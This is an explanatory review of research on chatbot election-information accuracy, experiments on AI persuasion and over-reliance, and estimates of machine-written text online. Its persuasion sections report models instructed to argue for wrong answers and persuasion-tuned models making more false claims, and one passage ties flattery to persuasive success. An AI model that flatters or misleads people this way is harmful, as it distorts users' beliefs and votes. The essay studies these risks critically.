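Questions about voting procedures have definite answers, which differ between states and sometimes between counties, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported a test from early 2024 in which most testers rated about half of the models' answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

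By June 2026 the results were much better, though far from perfect. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covered 2,400 answers from six models with web search enabled. The researchers asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about each of ten American states, in English and Spanish. Before grading the ordinary questions, they compiled full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

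In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the core right but were unclear or incomplete, and 12% were outdated or plainly inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past elections in 20% of its answers, even though it could search the web.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 English questions, once each, so a score of 64% has a margin of sampling error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error could therefore account for the differences among those four models, but not for GPT-5.5's lead over them.

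Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose to 18%. A voter who asks in Spanish is thus about 50% more likely to get wrong information than one who asks the same question in English.

McQue (2026) reported on a similar test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group had put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October's data were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a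 deadline.

Error rates varied widely around this average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is among the worst errors on this subject because people who relied on those dates could miss their chance to register.

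Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly used an interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI complained about an experiment designed "to elicit a particular response". The complaint applies better to NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates after they had declined, than to the accuracy figures.

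### AI answers in web search

Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links, so even people who never open a chatbot read AI-written answers. In the July test, NPR also collected these summaries from Google, Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo. The summaries debunked the false stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots did. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of them rejected the false story. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them did not reject it.

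Google replied that many of the supposed failures "provided useful context and links" and that such queries are rare. Both are fair points about the size of the problem. Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google said it had already updated some answers. These changes make later audits harder to interpret, because they improve the results when the same questions are tested again but may not improve answers to untested questions.

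A summary isn't trustworthy just because it has links. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI Overviews, in which the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google said that its overviews sometimes combine several pages. The rate of support is higher than LaMDA's 73% in 2022, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Google's earlier test graded whole responses and this one graded single claims.

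Google's product also changed while outsiders were studying it. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* began with 497 answers from Google AI and ChatGPT to voters' questions in the autumn of 2025. Around 2 February 2026, Google AI started replacing written summaries with lists of links, especially on elections. When the researchers asked it why, its answer cited efforts to reduce hallucinations and to make money from AI search. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no obvious access to its maker's reasons. The States United Democracy Center (2026) reported that, across nearly 1,000 answers, the two services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

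### Why the rates differ so much

In the voting audit, de la Fuente and colleagues put false claims about voting machines or noncitizen voters into their English questions. All six models refuted these claims at high rates, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. The same models got many plain questions about procedures wrong, even though adversarial questions, which testers write to provoke a mistake, should produce more errors than ordinary ones.

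A likely explanation is that journalists and officials have refuted famous false claims many times, while a change to one state's voting rules may appear only on an official page. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This agrees with the theory about rarely mentioned facts. Testers can therefore raise or lower the error rate by their choice of subject. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes to election rules, and they warn against reading their figures as a national average.

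The grading method can affect the reported error rate even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. Only the lower figure measures accuracy alone, and it depends on how long the answers are. If one claim in nine is wrong and the errors fall at random, a grader who counts claims would report an error rate of 11%, while a grader who counts nine-claim answers with at least one error would report about 65%.

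True-or-false grading also misses some harmful answers. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid addiction or domestic violence to review chatbot answers. One professional criticized the advice to set clear boundaries with an abusive partner, because announcing boundaries can provoke more violence. Participants also objected to answers that left out a safety plan or put the advice in the wrong order. A fact-checker might give such answers full marks, since these faults don't make any sentence false. Strict graders, who also look for omissions, sometimes come closer to measuring what matters to the user.

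AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer from its training alone, while the voting and propaganda audits tested chatbots that could search the web. Search helps with recent news and obscure deadlines, but it also brings in unreliable sources. In the propaganda test, sites aligned with foreign governments appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Kalai and colleagues add that training with right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds no answer.

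Accuracy also depends on which product people use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested free models, and Claude's, Sonnet 4.6, gave correct and complete answers only 64% of the time in English. Anthropic's most powerful models, however, lead the accuracy rankings on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI has a high hallucination rate on that benchmark but had the best results in the June voting audit. A leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person will see. Even two people using the same chatbot may get different answers, according to an MIT project that Hsu describes in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Most audits can't detect these differences because they use blank accounts and single questions. The MIT researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

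Most of these audits also lack a baseline. To judge a 14% error rate on voting questions, voters would need to know how often they would go wrong with a search engine, a neighbour or a busy county office. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but AI tools were becoming more accurate.

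NPR's propaganda test is valuable because, unlike the voting audits, it included search engines as a baseline. In this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so a single good link was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. Chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries failed more often, although the generous rule for links may exaggerate the difference. The test used only 15 false stories, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

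Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, now prefers to start with a chatbot when he looks for sources outside his own field. After it answers, he asks it to look at the evidence again, which he says usually produces a better answer.

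## Experiments on what people come to believe

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline does harm only if somebody believes it. Audits don't measure whether anyone does, since the people who grade the answers already know the right ones. Researchers have tried to find out with randomised experiments, in which they randomly assign who talks to a chatbot and how it behaves. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other respects, so the chatbot very probably caused a difference in what they believe afterwards.

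In some of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people. In others, they deliberately included wrong answers to see who would follow them. Others tested whether a chatbot could correct a false belief or teach people something true.

### Arguing with a chatbot about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

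On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with it. People who talked to GPT-4o moved about 10 points, while those who read a 200-word message by it moved about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly 4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of personalising the arguments, some of which used details such as age, gender and party, but personalisation added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently.

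Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which tailored messages and longer exchanges with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument. The result for personalisation agrees with the other research, but the result for conversation does not, so the advantage of talking over reading may depend on the topic or the model.

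On 4 December 2025, Nature published a study of voters by Hause Lin and colleagues. In the American part, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 participants to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him (Science in Poland, *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*). Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

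These shifts are much smaller than the 9.4 points in the UK study, probably partly because Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. When Lin's team tried a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about less, the shift reached double digits. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Canadian and Polish voters also knew their candidates before their 2025 elections, and the effect there was about three times as large as in the United States.

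### Persuasion by volume

Both research teams found that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. When Lin's team stopped the chatbot from citing facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In the UK study, models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence were more persuasive than models instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

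People ought to change their minds when they learn new facts, but some of the claims the models made were false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search grade 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its grades against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

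The researchers also tried other ways of changing the models, with the following results.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A second program picks the reply likely to persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
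| Instruction to use invented information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

The second and third rows are for open Llama models, and the last is for the largest of them. The first two changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate. Accuracy probably fell because a model pushed to make more claims runs out of good ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since the instruction to invent information didn't make the model more persuasive. But that instruction made the model only slightly less accurate, so the test doesn't show how persuasive a model that lied fluently and often would be.

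False claims can harm public knowledge even if they are only about as persuasive as true ones. Among conversations with the same number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive. Their results also don't suggest that participants penalised a model for errors. A string of specific factual claims seems to act as a surface cue, much like a list of references.

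The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

Lin's team told its chatbots to stick to facts, but they still made false claims. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them, so voters who talked to those chatbots got worse information through no fault of their own. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the models appear to reproduce an imbalance in the information available to them, since right-leaning Americans are more likely to share misleading content.

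### Machines against human persuaders

Cicero succeeded in only about 11% of its attempts to persuade wary Diplomacy players, but later models have done better against stronger competition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

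Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This fits the evidence that much of the AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of relevant information quickly, and little from rhetorical tricks that people can't learn. But people who want to persuade the public with a chatbot have no reason to slow it down.

In the last of these experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, though they usually speak to people, often face to face. The result therefore applies to text conversations and doesn't show that AI could replace a charity's door-to-door canvassers.

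*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a quiz that rewarded participants for doing well. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to persuade argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive both when it argued for right answers, which raised participants' scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. This may be partly because its messages expressed more conviction. Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

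### Signing a petition

Reporting a change of opinion in a survey takes no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

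The study had 14,779 UK participants across two experiments. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus payment.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it ($r = 0.05$). In the second experiment, the approach based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the approaches raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

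The lack of correlation is uncertain because there were only 15 combinations to compare. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. The differences in who responded are more informative. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. The chatbot often got sympathisers to act, so a large effect on signatures doesn't mean that it gave many people a new belief.

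### Cognitive surrender

Most people open a chatbot to get an answer, and it can mislead them even if nobody has told it to persuade. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online replication.

The experiments used puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if three bakers ice three cakes in three minutes, how long do 50 bakers need to ice 50 cakes? The answer is three minutes, because each baker ices one cake in that time, but many people think of 50. In the first experiment, 359 participants solved seven such puzzles, and 238 of them, chosen at random, could consult a version of ChatGPT as they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

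People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident in their work (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

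Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator. The 80% figure overstates cognitive surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. More than half the unaided answers were also wrong. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle, made the usual mistake and taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation.

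The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because random assignment rules out that explanation. It also understates the harm to participants who opened the chat. If wrong advice affected only the 53% of cases in which they did so, it must have lowered scores in those cases by about 27 points. By the same reasoning, correct advice raised scores by about 46 points.

These figures also imply that a rather bad adviser could be worth having. If the chatbot is right with probability $a$, participants with access to it should score

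$$0.710\,a + 0.315\,(1-a),$$

which equals the unaided score of 0.458 when $a \approx 0.36$. So access to the chatbot would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. This threshold is so low because the puzzles were designed to trip people up. On a question that nearly everyone can answer alone, even a good chatbot could do more harm than good.

The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. Their unaided score was 32.6%. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right with correct advice and 12.1% with wrong advice. They chose how often to use it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with, but the pattern is the same as in the first experiment.

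In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles solved | Working alone | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

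Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. I don't think this shows that they learned to handle the chatbot, or at least not only that, because trying harder helped with the puzzles in general. Even without advice, they scored about 22 points higher than people without payment or feedback. Wrong advice still left them 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points for the other group.

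Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after every puzzle, before getting any feedback. They were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice, so they could not rely on their confidence to tell them when to check.

People who said they trusted AI followed wrong advice more often, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test resisted it better. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments demonstrated the phenomenon cleanly but didn't fully describe everyday use. Logic puzzles are unusual in that a person can work out the answer from the question alone, which isn't possible for facts such as a voting deadline.

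### The disappearing "I don't know"

When asked a question of fact, people can also sensibly admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether advice from a chatbot makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model that almost always got them wrong.

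Without AI, participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with only 6% when they could ask the AI for advice. The next experiment replaced the live model with wrong answers prepared in advance, in case technical failures had distorted the result. Participants then declined to answer 44% of the questions without the advice and 3% with it.

A later experiment also measured people's confidence. Access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Even when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, as an AI summary does above search results, they declined to answer 1% of the questions instead of 35%.

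Some participants could win 10 cents for a correct answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, and declining to answer had no effect on their pay. Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend for testing models, this makes guessing worthwhile only above a set chance of being right, here 50%. These incentives, combined with reminders before every question, raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without. People with AI also asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers.

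Money had little effect on people's willingness to decline to answer, which is consistent with how confident they were. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had both access to AI and money at stake were about 74% confident in their answers but right only 17% of the time. Under these rules, anyone who is 74% sure should answer, so their decision made sense given their mistaken confidence.

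Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants didn't know how unreliable. Their experience of other chatbots may have given them good reason to expect a correct answer, and three leading models that the researchers tried were frequently right on all but the hardest question. The experiments show that people can apply their usual experience of AI to questions where it is a poor guide, with no sign of this in the answer, but they don't show that people are foolish to do so.

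### Whether people learn which advice to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

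When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistants appropriately, accepting advice from the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and from the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they apparently didn't notice over several conversations that one assistant was wrong about everything. It persuaded them 48% of the time, while the right one persuaded them 38% of the time.

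Participants also relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more cautious only when they saw it fail, so failures reduced trust more than successes built it. In another experiment, participants took an AI's advice more often than a person's (83% vs. 65%). Flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people will calibrate their trust reasonably well when they soon discover mistakes, as with a wrong recipe, but hardly at all when they don't. For much of what the public needs to know, people don't discover mistakes quickly.

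A warning may not be enough to protect people from a chatbot's influence. Participants in Lin's study of voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and their preferences still moved. But that warning was about the chatbot's purpose, and one about its accuracy might work differently. Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues tested payment or feedback, but not whether people judge better when to trust a chatbot if it cites its sources, admits uncertainty or carries a standing notice that it makes mistakes. Citations could even increase misplaced trust if people take a link as proof without opening it.

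### Correcting false beliefs and teaching facts

The same experiments also showed that accurate chatbots can help people. Correct advice raised puzzle scores by 25 points, and Claude improved people's quiz results when it argued for the truth. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants explained what they believed and why, and the model responded to those reasons. This is hard to do in a leaflet or a fact-checking article, because people who believe the same theory often base their belief on different details.

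Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared chatbots with web search, which most accuracy audits don't do. They found that people learned about as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves, so using the chatbot instead did no damage on average. It would still help busy voters if it took them less effort.

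A model that can answer one person's reasons for believing in a conspiracy can just as well answer another person's reasons for doubting one. In both cases it tailors its reply to what the person has just written, which has little to do with the profiles of age and party that added 0.43 points in the UK study.

There is little evidence that true claims are much easier to defend than false ones. If they were, persuasive machines would on balance spread knowledge, and the conspiracy result would be expected. In the quiz, Claude persuaded people of wrong answers as well as right ones. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and that some wrong positions were hard to defend coherently. These effects offer only a small safeguard against false persuasion.

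The instructions matter more, since the same model helped or harmed people depending on which answer the researchers had told it to defend. When nobody has told a model what to argue, as with most everyday questions, whether people end up better informed depends on how accurate the model is on the subject. The UK study covers a case in between. The researchers told its models to persuade people but, except in one test, did not tell them to make up information. The instructions and training that made the models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate.

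### From a rating scale to public opinion

These effects cannot simply be multiplied by the number of people who use chatbots. Nearly all the participants talked to the AI as part of a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that paying people to do this secures a level of attention that may be hard to get elsewhere. In the earlier UK study, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they went on for seven on average, so people evidently find these conversations interesting once they have begun. However, Hackenburg and colleagues describe getting people to engage voluntarily as perhaps the most important obstacle to persuasion in the real world.

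Suppose that a campaign gets 5% of the electorate to have one conversation each, that each conversation moves people by 9.4 points, and that 40% of the effect lasts until the election. The average voter then moves by

$$0.05 \times 9.4 \times 0.4 \approx 0.19$$

points on a 100-point scale. If the other side does the same, much of even that will cancel out. A campaign that reached half of the electorate would achieve ten times as much, so everything depends on reach, which these experiments don't measure.

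People can change their rating of a policy without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody softened slightly or that a few people changed sides, which would affect an election very differently. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. That is a share of votes, so comparing it with a 2-point or 3-point change in a rating overstates the chatbot's relative effect.

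*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* offers a useful standard for a lasting effect. It counts a belief as fully handed over to an AI if the person holds it because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and continues to reason and act from it later. The UK opinion study covers the first condition and, with its one-month follow-up, some of the third. The petition experiments measured action, but straight after the conversation and mostly among people who already agreed. A month is also short compared with the years over which people form their political views or might use the same chatbot every day.

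The doubts about reach apply much less to the experiments on reliance, because a person who asks a question is already looking for an answer. That person also has no opponent offering a different one. An opposing advertisement may rebut a false claim about a ballot measure, but a wrong dose or deadline usually goes uncorrected until someone acts on it.

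## Machine-written text in science, news, courts and reference sites

The critics of 2022 feared that wrong answers from language models would mislead individual users and also enter the sources everyone else relies on. Testing the second fear requires measuring how much published text comes from language models and how much of that text is false. Falsehood is much harder to measure, and researchers have done it best for references, because they can check whether a cited work exists.

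### Two ways to measure machine text

One way to estimate how much text is machine-written is to run each document through a detector, a program trained on examples of human and machine writing, and count how many it flags. Suppose that 5% of texts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Out of 1,000 texts, it would flag 45 of the 50 machine-written ones and 19 of the 950 human-written ones. About 30% of its flags (19 of 64) would be wrong, so a teacher who punished every flagged student would punish many innocent ones.

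The same detector can still measure a large collection well. If it catches a share $s$ of the machine texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.064 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.05.$$

This works only if $s$ and $f$ are right for the texts being studied. Researchers can estimate $f$ by running the detector on writing from before ChatGPT. $s$ is harder to estimate because it depends on which model people used and how much they edited its output.

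The other method ignores individual documents and looks for changes in vocabulary. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT, from the notorious "delves" to the ordinary "these". In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Even if every abstract that a model had touched contained the word, at least a quarter of abstracts must have been touched to produce that increase:

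$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.25.$$

Searching for a single word gives only a minimum estimate, since many machine-edited abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for papers with at least one word from a larger set. Nearly every machine-edited paper has one, so the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the estimate was within two percentage points of it.

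Its weak point is the prediction of how scientists would be writing now if ChatGPT had never existed. Nobody can observe that, and the 2018 to 2022 trend becomes a worse guide every year. People may pick up words that models use often by reading their output, or avoid those words so their own writing doesn't look machine-written. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers and identified slightly over a thousand affected words, some of which became more common and then less common. A falling count of "delve" could mean that fewer authors use models, that authors delete the word, or that newer models write it less often.

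### How much of science, news and the web is machine-written

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of a language model somewhere in the text. This is far higher than most earlier estimates, which were often minimums, but it fits surveys in which most researchers say they use such tools. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) suggests that the practice is also common in astronomy.

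The 89% figure includes papers with just one polished paragraph as well as papers that a model wrote from start to finish. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared random passages of equal length, they found signs of a model in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. Use was also much higher outside the mainly English-speaking countries (72% compared with 37% over all of 2025), which suggests that many authors want help with their English.

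Language models also write some of the reviews that decide what gets published. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it to later ones. For ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022 and 392 of 1,961 (20%) from 2025. For the journal Nature Communications, the share flagged reached 12% in 2025. The near-zero result for 2022 is good evidence that false flags are rare, but the machine-written examples all came from one model with one set of instructions, so the detector may miss other kinds. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, found a similar share, 21%, in the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference.

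Some peer reviewers used language models after promising not to. ICML, a machine-learning conference, let some of its 2026 reviewers use them in limited ways and banned others from using them at all. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) warns of a loop in which machine-written reviews judge machine-written papers.

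The share in newspapers is lower. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed 5.2% as fully machine-generated and 3.9% as mixed. False positives probably account for very little of this, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

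Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from 10% to 50%, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages of any age, most of which may long predate ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted only newly published sites. The marketing agency Graphite, cited in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), looked at new articles, blog posts and listicles, which are the easiest to mass-produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included every language and corrected for errors by AI-text detectors.

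| Estimate | Pages counted | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, any age | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All languages, any age | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, early 2025 | English, newly published | 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios, 2025 to 2026 | New articles, posts and listicles | about 50% |

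The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, since both teams sampled pages of any age from the same web archive and used the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for machine text that the detector missed. But assuming the detector wrongly flags about 1% of human pages, as their samples from 2021 suggest, the formula above turns 10% into 24% only if the detector catches fewer than 40% of machine-written pages. Differences in how the teams chose pages probably contribute to the gap. The "over a third" figure is also less reliable than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center.

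All of these figures are well below Europol's forecast. In 2022, the European Union's police agency expected 90% of online content to be machine-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite's figure for new articles has stayed near 50% for more than a year. Visokay and colleagues, however, found that the machine-written share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the previous two years. The two results are compatible because, if half of all new articles are machine-written, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages are added.

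Most machine-written text is on sites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. They found machine text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. A typical reader therefore probably sees less machine text than the average across all pages suggests. A company that gathers web pages to train a new model may collect it at the full average rate, which is why these figures matter for model collapse.

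### How much machine text is false

None of these shares measures how much of the text is wrong. A Korean biologist who asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an accurate paper adds to the 89% but makes the paper easier to read. People also write nonsense without using a language model.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become less accurate. They sampled pages from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025 and compared each month's rate of false statements with its amount of machine text. They found no significant relationship, and the correlation was negative ($\rho = -0.19$), but with so few months they could easily have missed a modest increase in falsehood. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, on their measure, and much more cheerful in tone. These results fit the concern that machine text narrows the range of ideas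 better than the concern that it spreads falsehoods.

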